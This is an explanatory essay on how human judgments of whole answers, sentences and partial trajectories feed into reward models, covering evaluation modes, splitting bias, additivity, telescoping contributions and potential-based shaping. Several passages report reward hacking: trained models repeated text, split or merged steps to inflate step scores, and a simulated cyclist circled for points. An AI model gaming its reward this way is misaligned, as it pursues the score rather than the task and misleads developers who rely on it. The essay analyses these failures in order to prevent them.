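Annotators can also see a complete answer alone or beside another one. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call judging an option alone separate evaluation and judging it beside another joint evaluation. The comparisons developers usually collect for reward models are joint evaluations, while a rating of a single answer is a separate one.

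Dividing something into parts can reverse people's preferences. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale, in a store where sets usually cost $30 to $60. A small set had 24 pieces, all intact. A large set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The large set therefore had seven more intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the broken ones away.

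| What the students saw | Price for the small set (24 intact) | Price for the large set (31 intact, 9 broken) |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only the large set offered over $9 less than students who saw only the small one, but those who saw both offered more for the large set.

Hsee's explanation is that people who evaluate an option alone rely mostly on the features that are easy to judge without a comparison, even when those features matter less. A comparison lets them use the harder features too. A shopper who sees only one set can't easily tell whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but she knows that broken saucers are bad. When she sees both sets, she can compare the number of intact pieces.

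The same thing happened with job applicants. Hsee told students about two programmers, one who had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar language and averaged grades of 3.0 out of 5, and another who had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. Students knew what good grades looked like but didn't know how many programs was a lot. Those who saw only one applicant would have paid the one with better grades about $5,900 more. Those who saw both would have paid the more experienced one $2,000 more.

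Two experiments tested the explanation by making a difficult feature easier to judge. In one, 294 students rated a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an exam score. When they knew nothing about the exam, an applicant with 1,400 points got an average rating of 5.8 and one with 1,100 points got 5.1. When they learned that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 8.3 and 3.0.

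The other experiment removed a reversal altogether. In it, 202 students said what they would pay for two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent sound distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. Everyone knew that less distortion was better, but few knew what counted as low. Some students also learned the usual range, 0.002 to 0.012 percent.

| What the students knew and saw | Price for the player with better sound | Price for the player with more discs |
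|---|---|---|
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |

Students who weren't given the range preferred the larger player when each saw only one, and the better-sounding player when they saw both. Students who were given the range preferred the better-sounding player in both cases. This is stronger evidence than the dinnerware prices, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the reversal disappeared.

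Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people and reproduced half of the dinnerware result. People who saw a single set again valued the small one more, by 0.76 standard deviations compared with 0.97 in the original. But people who saw both sets valued them almost equally, with a difference of 0.09, down from 0.37, that could easily have been chance. A similar study of ice cream, which compared 7 ounces overflowing a small cup with 8 ounces in a cup too big for it, did reproduce the full reversal. So there is good evidence that visible flaws lower the value of something people judge alone, but whether a comparison reverses the ranking seems to depend on the case.

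Joint evaluation helps people notice that 31 plates and cups are more than 24, but Hsee doesn't conclude that it is the better method. He imagines a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both. The critic may recommend the version that readers would enjoy less, because each reader will see only one. Chatbot users also usually see only one answer. But a user may be happy with an answer that omits a warning she needed, and only someone who had seen a fuller answer would notice the omission. Joint evaluation may therefore reveal more about quality, though separate evaluation may better predict satisfaction.

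Comparisons can also exaggerate small differences. In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will affect their happiness later. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The *Distinction Bias* page in FORRT's public record of replications lists the result as mixed. People who compared outcomes overestimated the difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies of a book, but not between outcomes that differed in kind.

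Suppose one reply to the painkiller question is short and flawless, while another gives the same advice and adds a correct warning about a further drug, but has two clumsy sentences. Given the findings above, annotators who rate each reply on its own should tend to favor the short one, because clumsy sentences are easy to spot but few annotators will know what a complete answer would contain. Annotators who compare the two replies should give more credit for the extra warning. This difference should shrink if the annotators are pharmacists, or if the instructions list what a complete answer covers.

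### Splitting a criterion

Dividing the criteria can change the verdict too. Decision analysts, who help people choose between complicated options, often ask a client to list her objectives, divide them into attributes and give each attribute a weight. An option's overall score is then the weighted sum of its scores on the attributes, as in a rubric. In principle, dividing an objective into more attributes shouldn't change its total weight.

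In practice, dividing an objective into parts can change the verdict on the whole by changing how much weight people give that objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people the same three objectives but described them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several methods of eliciting weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the weights were inferred from people's judgments of complete options than when people weighted each attribute directly. Weber and colleagues suggest that an attribute comes to mind more easily when it is listed explicitly.

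Later researchers proposed a different mechanism. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* assumes that people start by giving every item in a group equal weight and then adjust toward their real priorities, but not far enough. For illustration, suppose an annotator moves exactly halfway. If there are $n$ criteria and her real weight for one of them is $v$, the weight she reports is

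$$w = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\,v$$

Suppose a person's true preferences give accuracy 60 percent of the weight, clarity 20 percent and tone 20 percent. A developer then replaces "tone" with "friendliness" and "respect", each of which has a true weight of 10 percent.

| Criterion | Her real weight | Reported, tone as one item | Reported, tone as two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
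| Clarity | 20 | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| Tone | 20 | 26.7 | 35.0 |

Tone has gained more than 8 points although her values haven't changed. On this account, the developer could avoid the increase by asking for weights in two stages. The annotator would first divide 100 points among accuracy, clarity and tone, then divide tone's share between friendliness and respect. Tone would stay at 26.7, which is still too high but no longer depends on how many items describe it.

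By analogy, a rubric with one line about accuracy and three about tone should favor polite answers more than the same annotators would if they judged each answer as a whole. If the annotators choose the weights, the cause would be the bias that Weber and colleagues found. If every line is worth one point, the rubric would favor polite answers even without that bias, because tone counts three times as much as accuracy. Inferring the weights from annotators' judgments of whole answers should help, but in the 1988 study that approach only reduced the bias.

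## When can judgments of parts be added up to a judgment of the whole?

A developer who collects a grade for every sentence has to turn the grades back into one verdict, and the simplest way is to add them. This gives the right total if each sentence is worth the same amount whatever else the answer contains. Mathematicians call the property additivity. If $v(A)$ is the value of one thing and $v(B)$ the value of another, additivity requires that

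$$v(A + B) = v(A) + v(B)$$

Many ordinary things fail this test. A left shoe and a right shoe are complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Two copies of the same newspaper are substitutes, meaning they are worth less than that sum.

### Why additivity makes bracketing harmless

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, consider a person who makes two choices and cares only about the combined result. They measure the value of a bundle by the most she would pay for it. They prove that making the choices separately (narrow bracketing) and making them together (broad bracketing) lead to the same decisions in every possible pair of choices if and only if her values are additive.

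The "if" half holds because, when values are additive, each shoe adds the same amount whether or not she gets the other one, so she loses nothing by ignoring the other choice.

The "only if" half works by finding prices at which the two kinds of people part ways. Suppose she would pay $1 for either shoe alone and $50 for the pair, and a shop offers each shoe separately for $20. A narrow bracketer declines both. A broad bracketer pays $40 for a pair worth $50. With substitutes, the mistake runs the other way. If one newspaper is worth $3 to her, a second copy is worth nothing, and each copy costs $2, a narrow bracketer buys both and pays $4 for $3 worth of news. Whenever the value of a combination differs from the sum of the separate values, someone can find prices like these. (The proof assumes that she can pay in money or something similar, and that tiny changes in price don't make her values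 jump.)

The result covers every possible pair of choices, but the two kinds of bracketing can agree by chance on any single pair. At 50 cents a shoe, for example, everyone buys both shoes, however they bracket the choice. So sentence scores may fail to be additive even if their sum picks the same winner as the overall scores in a few hundred comparisons.

Additivity is also demanding. Together with the assumption about tiny changes, it implies that value rises in proportion to quantity, so the tenth newspaper must be worth as much as the first. A weaker property, separability, allows the value of food to level off as long as it doesn't depend on other things, such as how much work the person does. Separability is enough to justify adding the values of two choices when one determines all the food and the other all the work. By analogy, a developer could safely add a score for everything an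 answer says about kidneys to a score for everything it says about dosage, if the value of each part doesn't depend on the other. Separability wouldn't justify adding scores for two sentences that are both about kidneys, because the value of one could depend on the other.

### Paid work with the same total

Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested bracketing with 929 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, of whom 767 finished. The task was to decode strings of twelve letters into numbers. The decoding table changed every time, making it hard to get faster with practice, so the researchers expected each extra string to feel worse than the last. They asked how much extra pay people would need to decode 15 more strings.

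One group saw totals, such as decoding 15 strings for $6 or 30 for a higher payment. A second group saw the same totals split into two parts. The first part, given in a note at the top of the page, was 15 required strings and $2 for completing the study. The second was a choice between no additional strings for an extra $4 and 15 additional strings for a larger extra payment. A third group saw almost the same offers as the second but had no required strings.

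| What participants saw | Average extra pay they wanted, first offer | Average extra pay they wanted, second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | $2.88 | $2.99 |
| Extras on top of 15 required strings | $2.07 | $2.70 |
| The same extras, nothing required | $2.31 | $2.74 |

The first two groups faced identical total work and pay, so broad bracketers should have accepted the work for the same amount in both. People who saw extras accepted it for 81 cents less in the first offer and 29 cents less in the second, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The last two groups faced the same extras but different totals, so narrow bracketers should have accepted the work for the same amount in both. The differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance.

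Fallucchi and Kaufmann estimate the effect of bracketing at 13 to 28 percent. The averages above give 28 percent for the first offer but only about 10 percent for the second. The 13 percent figure matches a comparison with a fourth group, who saw the total work but only the extra pay and wanted $2.50 in the first offer.

The averages may understate the effect. The list of payments stopped at an extra $4, and the researchers recorded anyone who refused that as wanting $4.25. Between a quarter and a third of the people who saw totals refused the extra $4, compared with 12 to 20 percent of those who saw extras on top of required work.

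The first offer is also the better test, because the experiment can detect bracketing only if values are not additive. If the thirtieth string were no more tedious than the first, people would want the same pay for 15 more strings however many they already had to do. In the first offer, people who were shown totals wanted clearly more pay than people who had no required strings, as we would expect if people tire as they work. In the second offer, that difference could have been due to chance.

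To combine the two pieces, people only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the extra payment. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that people were making a mistake, since nobody would sensibly accept lower pay to avoid such easy arithmetic.

### What a sum of isolated scores rewards

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) describes a narrow bracketer facing two gambles as someone who works out the sure amount she would accept in place of each gamble, then adds the two amounts. A reward that adds up separately judged sentences has the same form:

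$$R = v(x_1) + v(x_2) + \dots + v(x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the sentences and $v$ is the score each one gets alone. A developer who trains a model on this sum assumes the sentences are neither complements nor substitutes.

The painkiller answer contains both. Suppose, on a new scale, that each of the two warnings (sentences 3 and 4) is worth 2 alone, and that together they are still worth 2 because the patient learns the same thing from each. The reassurance (sentence 1) is worth −1 alone, since some patients would act on it and come to harm. Its qualification (sentence 2) is worth 0 alone, because nobody can tell what "that" refers to. Sentences 1 and 2 together are worth 3, because they answer the question correctly. If the two pairs don't affect each other, the full answer is worth 5.

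The table compares these values with three ways of combining the isolated scores.

| Version of the answer | Real value | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 to 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Both warnings only | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One warning only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two warnings have a higher total than the full answer, although they don't answer the patient's question. A model trained on this total would learn to delete the reassurance, which lowers the total by a point, and to repeat the warning, which adds 2 points each time, so that ten copies would score 20.

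The error in the total for the full answer understates the errors in its parts. The sum is 2 too high for the warnings and 4 too low for the first pair, so the total is only 2 below the real value. In another answer, the two errors could cancel exactly.

Training runs have produced this kind of repetition. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with an ordinary process reward model that scored each step. The reward climbed quickly while the answers grew long and repetitive and accuracy fell. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward depended on how many of the human critics' points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. With a more balanced measure and longer training,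 it repeated identical critiques, and the reward for its final verdicts declined. The developers then had the scoring program check for repetition before computing similarity.

Averaging removes the reward for repeating a warning but creates a reward for leaving things out, since a single warning scores 2 and the full answer scores 0.75. A model can also raise its average by changing the number of steps. One wrong step in 4 leaves 75 percent correct, but if the model splits the easy work into 19 correct steps, one wrong step leaves 95 percent correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models did this when the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward. Under another rule that divided by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into one step, because a single correct step earned a perfect score.

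*Stop Summation* (2025) values a solution by its worst remaining step. Taking the minimum makes sense in mathematics, and it gives no credit for repeating a warning. But the minimum for the full painkiller answer is −1, because of the reassurance, so this rule would also remove the good passage. It handles substitutes but not complements.

### Scoring what each part adds

The repair is to score each sentence by how much it changes the value of everything written so far. If $V_i$ is the value of the answer up to and including sentence $i$, and $V_0$ is the value of an empty answer, the contribution of sentence $i$ is

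$$c_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$$

For the painkiller answer, with an empty answer worth 0, the contributions are:

| Sentence | Score alone | Value of the answer so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reassurance | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Qualification | 0 | 3 | +4 |
| 3. First warning | 2 | 5 | +2 |
| 4. Second warning | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | | 5 |

The contributions add up to 5, the real value of the answer. This is true for any values, because each intermediate value appears twice in the sum, once with a plus and once with a minus:

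$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_n - V_{n-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. The second warning now scores 0, as would a tenth. The qualification scores 4 because it turns a dangerous claim into a sound one.

This reward is still a sum of scores for parts. Summing the scores assumes additivity only if each part is scored without considering the others.

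Zhang and colleagues built a reward of this kind for mathematics. Their model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The step's reward is $\log(1 - h_t)$. A step with a 5 percent risk of error gets about −0.05, and one with a 50 percent risk gets about −0.69. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the steps' probabilities of being right, so the total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, an extra step can't raise the total.

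In the same training setup, this reward did not cause the repetition that the ordinary process reward model did. The model trained with it solved 77.8 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 71.6 percent for the model trained with the ordinary reward. On a harder set from the 2024 AIME competition, the figures were 43.3 percent and 10 percent. The two reward models also learned from their labels in different ways, so the telescoping form may not explain all of the improvement.

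### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached the same formula from a different starting point. They often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way to help a program learn a task whose real reward comes only at the end. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated cyclist that received rewards for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in circles. If riding 3 meters toward the goal earns 3 points and riding away loses none, every lap earns 3 points, so the cyclist can keep collecting points without reaching the goal.

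Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 1, the cyclist gains 3 points riding toward the goal and loses 3 riding away, so a lap earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with $\gamma$ below 1, single moves around a lap can still earn positive bonuses. But from any starting point, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total however the cyclist rides, so they can't make circling better than riding to the goal.

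Ng and colleagues proved that the best behavior with these bonuses is also the best behavior without them. They also proved that no other form of bonus based on moves between situations guarantees this, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Sentence contributions fit this scheme exactly. Suppose the real reward is the value of the complete answer, given after the last sentence. Let the potential be the value of the answer so far, and set it to zero once the answer is finished. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward for each sentence is the change in value it produces. For the last sentence, this is the value of the complete answer minus the value just before that sentence. So the best answer under these sentence rewards is also the best under the single score for the whole, and the model gets useful feedback earlier.

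The potential must be set to zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition on the potential in tasks of finite length. As long as it is met, the potential can be wrong without changing which behavior is best. If an annotator mistakenly puts the value after sentence 2 at 1 instead of 3, the contributions become −1, +2, +4 and 0, which still add up to 5. The credit goes to the wrong sentence, but the incentive for the whole answer does not change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that bad potentials can still slow learning. An error in the value of the finished answer does not cancel, so the method protects developers only against bad judgments of fragments.

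The converse is also useful when a developer keeps the score for the whole answer and adds isolated sentence scores as a bonus. These bonuses don't have the required form, and they again reward repetition. Each further copy of the warning adds 2 points of bonus, although the value of the painkiller answer stays at 5.

For the same mathematical reason, comparisons of complete answers can't reveal what each sentence is worth. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if two reward functions give totals that differ by the same constant for every possible course of events, the functions differ only by this kind of shaping (apart from rewards for moves that can never happen). Adding the same constant to every total doesn't change a Bradley-Terry comparison. In the earlier example, the first three sentences could score −1, 2 and 1 or 0.5,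 0.5 and 1. The second set gives the first sentence 1.5 points more and the next sentence 1.5 points less, so the total is the same and no comparison of complete answers could tell the two sets apart.

### What the repair costs

Credit now depends on order. If the model writes the second warning before the first, the second gets 2 and the first gets 0, though the patient reads the same two sentences. A developer could average each sentence's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. The reassurance would then get 1, the qualification 2 and each warning 1, which still total 5. But this requires values for arrangements nobody would write, such as an answer that opens with "That holds only for a day or two."

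A good passage can also look bad halfway through. The reassurance gets −1 even though the answer would be worse without it. This is harmless if a training method also counts everything that follows, because the 4 points for the qualification outweigh the −1. But a program that discards unpromising drafts after each sentence would discard this one before the qualification was written.

Many contributions may be zero. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step in a mathematical solution by the change in average accuracy since the previous step, and finds that accuracy stays the same across many steps because progress often takes several. It therefore looks a few steps ahead and gives the earlier step a reduced share of any large change that follows. This provides more feedback, but unless that share is subtracted from the later step's reward, the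 same gain is counted twice and the rewards no longer add up to the change in value.

### Isolated and contextual judgments

An annotator can score a sentence on its own merits (an isolated judgment) or by how much better or worse it makes the answer (a contextual judgment). The two scores are the same when the value of an answer is the sum of the values of its sentences. Otherwise, only contextual judgments add up to the value of the whole answer.

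The bracketing experiments suggest that annotators may judge a part in isolation even when they can see the rest of the answer. Similarly, a process reward model can read every earlier step and still score only whether the current step is correct, in which case it would also score a repeat of a correct step as correct.

Asking explicitly about the difference may not be enough either. In a follow-up experiment, Fallucchi and Kaufmann described the additional strings as coming "after" the 15 required ones, to remind people that they would already be tired. The average pay people wanted rose from $2.07 to $2.27 in the first offer and from $2.70 to $2.96 in the second, but both increases could have been due to chance. People wanted the most pay when the researchers did the addition and showed them the totals.

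This suggests asking annotators to rate the answer so far after each sentence, then having a computer subtract consecutive ratings to get each sentence's contribution. This takes more work, since an annotator who rereads from the beginning each time reads 10 sentences to judge a four-sentence answer and 820 to judge a forty-sentence one. The contributions are also noisier than the ratings. If each rating has an independent random error of about 1 point, the difference between two ratings has an error of about 1.4, which makes it hard to distinguish a contribution of 0 from one of 2 without several annotators.

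The annotator also needs to know how to value an unfinished answer. If she imagines that the painkiller answer stops after the reassurance, she should rate it −1. If she expects three out of four such answers to end up worth 5 and the rest to stop there, she should rate it 3.5, the average. The contributions telescope under either reading if she uses it throughout, but the reassurance looks like a mistake under the first and may look like a promising start under the second.

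## What is a person reporting when she judges a fragment?

An annotator who scores the reassurance at the start of the painkiller answer could be rating the sentence itself, the answer she expects to follow it, or the decision to open that way. Researchers who train simulated robots and vehicles face the same ambiguity, because their annotators often judge short clips from the middle of a task. These researchers have written the three readings as formulas and tested some of them on people.

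### Three formulas for one clip

A delivery van on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. In one clip, the van makes two moves toward the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. It loses 2 points in both clips, but most people would presumably prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a pair like this to show a problem with the usual interpretation of such judgments.

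The usual reading is partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$\text{partial return} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people choose between clips on this basis, and most later work has done the same.

The second reading includes the van's prospects. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that a perfect driver could expect to earn from situation $s$ onward. The change in expected return is

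$$\text{change} = (r_1 + \dots + r_n) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose both vans start 4 moves from the destination, so $V^*$ is −4 at the start. The first van ends 2 moves away, so its change is −2 − 2 + 4 = 0. The second ends 6 moves away, so its change is −2 − 6 + 4 = −4.

The third reading, regret, concerns the quality of the decisions. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the most the driver could expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Regret adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

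$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

If every action has a predictable result, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two differ when luck is involved. For example, buying a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million is a $1 mistake whether or not it wins, because the ticket is worth $1 on average.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
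|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves toward the destination | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 999,998 | 999,998 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Partial return can even favor the worse clip. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost points, so its partial return is lower.

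### Which formula fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a task in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, all in imaginary money. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Each worker learned the rules by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

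The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate both quantities for every clip and see which better predicted people's choices. The average penalty, calculated as in the Bradley-Terry model, was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Partial return therefore gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 54 percent, and regret gave them roughly 57 percent. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual choices well. The grid may have put regret at a disadvantage, because the researchers designed it to make bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find.

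Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people tended to choose the van whose position had improved more, so they considered more than the rewards in the clip. The experiment can't show whether they judged the van's decisions or its prospects, because nothing in this grid depended on luck.

The researchers also fitted reward functions to the judgments and tested how well a van would drive if it followed them. With about 180 or more judgments, both formulas always led to near-perfect driving, though the regret formula usually did slightly better. With between 18 and 91 judgments, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often, although at 18 the overall difference between the formulas could have been due to chance.

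When partial return is used to compare clips that each last three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for each move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the comparison unchanged. The judgments therefore fit a van that loses 1 point per move and one that gains 1 point per move equally well, even though the second van would earn the most by never arriving. Knox and colleagues collected additional comparisons to reduce this problem. Without them, the rewards learned with partial return produced worse driving than random moves.

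The same problem could arise with text. If annotators only compare passages with the same number of sentences, a developer who fits a score for each sentence can't tell from those comparisons whether an extra sentence is worth writing.

### When a developer mistakes decision quality for reward

A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), works out what happens if people judge decisions but the developer assumes they are judging partial return. The score the developer learns for each action is then an estimate of that action's regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation should score 0, and every other action should score less.

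If the scores are exact, the mistake does no harm. The highest total an agent can get is 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. These scores are a case of the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues studied, with $V^*$ as the potential. In simulations, agents learned faster from the scores than from the real rewards.

But learned scores are never exact, and comparisons don't determine the zero point. Suppose the best move in each square scores 0.1 instead of 0. A van can then collect 0.1 per move forever by driving in circles, so it gains nothing by arriving. If every move scores slightly below zero, the van loses less by ending the task as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

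Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in which a program, not people, judged the clips. They compared agents that added up the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched the predicted bias toward continuing or stopping. Performance improved when the comparisons included clips that ran past the end of the task, where every reward is 0. Including these clips moved the best scores closer to zero but did not remove the bias entirely.

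A rating scale could cause the same trouble in text. If annotators rate from 1 to 7 how well chosen each sentence is, even the worst sentence earns a point, so a developer who adds up the ratings rewards the model for every sentence it adds. To avoid this, the best available choice would have to score 0, whether that choice is to write a particular sentence or to stop.

The distinction matters much less when people judge complete responses. Knox and colleagues point out that systems such as InstructGPT treat a whole response as a single action and look for the response with the highest score. The procedure is the same whether that score measures reward or decision quality.

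### Telling people what to judge

A developer might try to remove the ambiguity by telling annotators which reading to use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery van. Each time, they steered one group toward partial return and another toward regret, and kept a third as a control.

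In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return displayed beside it, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers. A developer could not show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires knowing the reward function that the judgments are supposed to reveal.

In the next experiment, participants, ten in each group, were trained to calculate partial return or regret and practiced choosing between clips with feedback. The final question also named the quantity they had learned, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far." The results therefore combine the effects of the training and the question.

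Finally, they changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered toward that rule.

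| Method | Partial return: control → steered | Regret: control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Question wording | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the number and training them each worked for both rules. Changing the question moved people about ten points toward partial return but had no detectable effect for regret. One likely reason is that people already leaned toward regret without being steered, which left less room for improvement.

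The new game involved a spaceship instead of a van, and again had ten people per group. People trained in partial return applied it to this game, but training in regret had no measurable effect on people's choices. The people trained in regret also found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired them out.

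Another experiment, also with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and the change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The researchers wrote one question to target each measure, but neither question significantly shifted people's choices toward its intended measure. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people think about the van's prospects, but it significantly shifted their choices toward regret.

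These experiments are small. When testing the effect of the question wording, the researchers treated more than 400 choices per group as separate data points, although only nine people made them. They also excluded 33 of the 60 people in that experiment, and 19 of the 49 in the main training experiment, for failing comprehension or attention checks. Ordinary annotators might follow the instructions less closely.

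Even so, the results suggest that clear instructions can make judgments of fragments easier to interpret. In most of the experiments, steering people toward a rule also led to better learned rewards when the developer's algorithm assumed the same rule. The clearest exception was training people to judge by partial return in the original game. This made their choices fit the rule better but produced worse learned rewards. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of distinguishing rewards that differ by a constant.

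The same results show how much a label depends on the instructions. People trained to judge by partial return did so in about three quarters of their choices, but on average they rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained to judge by regret rated their agreement at 6.3. An instruction can therefore make a label easier to interpret but a poorer record of what the person values.

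People don't always follow a score they are shown. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics study in which five volunteers could see each clip's total reward, which the designers had provided as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or took an indirect path.

### What a sentence score could mean

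The three readings give very different scores when applied to the painkiller answer. The table uses the earlier values, with 5 for the best possible answer, and the earlier assumption that three in four answers that open with the reassurance turn out well.

| Question to the annotator | Sentence 1, the reassurance | Sentence 4, the repeated warning |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this sentence by itself? | −1 | 2 |
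| How good will the finished answer probably be? | 3.5 | 5 |
| How far does this sentence fall short of the best choice here? | 0 | 0 |

The reassurance is harmful by itself, but it is promising as an opening and not a mistake as a decision, because the best answer can still follow it. The repeated warning gets 5 for its prospects only because the answer was already good, and it doesn't count as a mistake because these values include no penalty for repetition.

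An annotator's judgment of a fragment can depend on what she expects the model to write next, and she may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that models her choice as based on regret and assumes she knows the map will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake.

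Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its partial return plus the person's estimate of what will follow. Their algorithm learns the rewards and the estimates as separate functions, and they prove that under certain assumptions this recovers what the person wants even if her beliefs are false. *SP3O* (2026) also objects that regret requires the person to know how the environment works.

For the painkiller answer, an annotator may rate the reassurance highly because she trusts the model to add the missing qualification in the next sentence. A developer who mistakes her rating for approval of the reassurance alone would reward reckless reassurance.

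### What a step score could mean

A person judging a step in a mathematical solution may also be reporting whether the step is true or false. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and begins with "1 + 2 = 3, and 3 + 3 = 6." The step is correct. Its prospects are fair if the model completes such a long sum correctly 80 percent of the time. It is still a poor decision if pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on would succeed 98 percent of the time. And if only the final answer earns a reward, the step's partial return is 0, as it is for every step before the last.

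Developers use several of these meanings. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes models that check whether the current step is correct from models that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers call both "process reward models". It also notes that correctness can become ambiguous after the first error, since a later step may follow perfectly from a false one.

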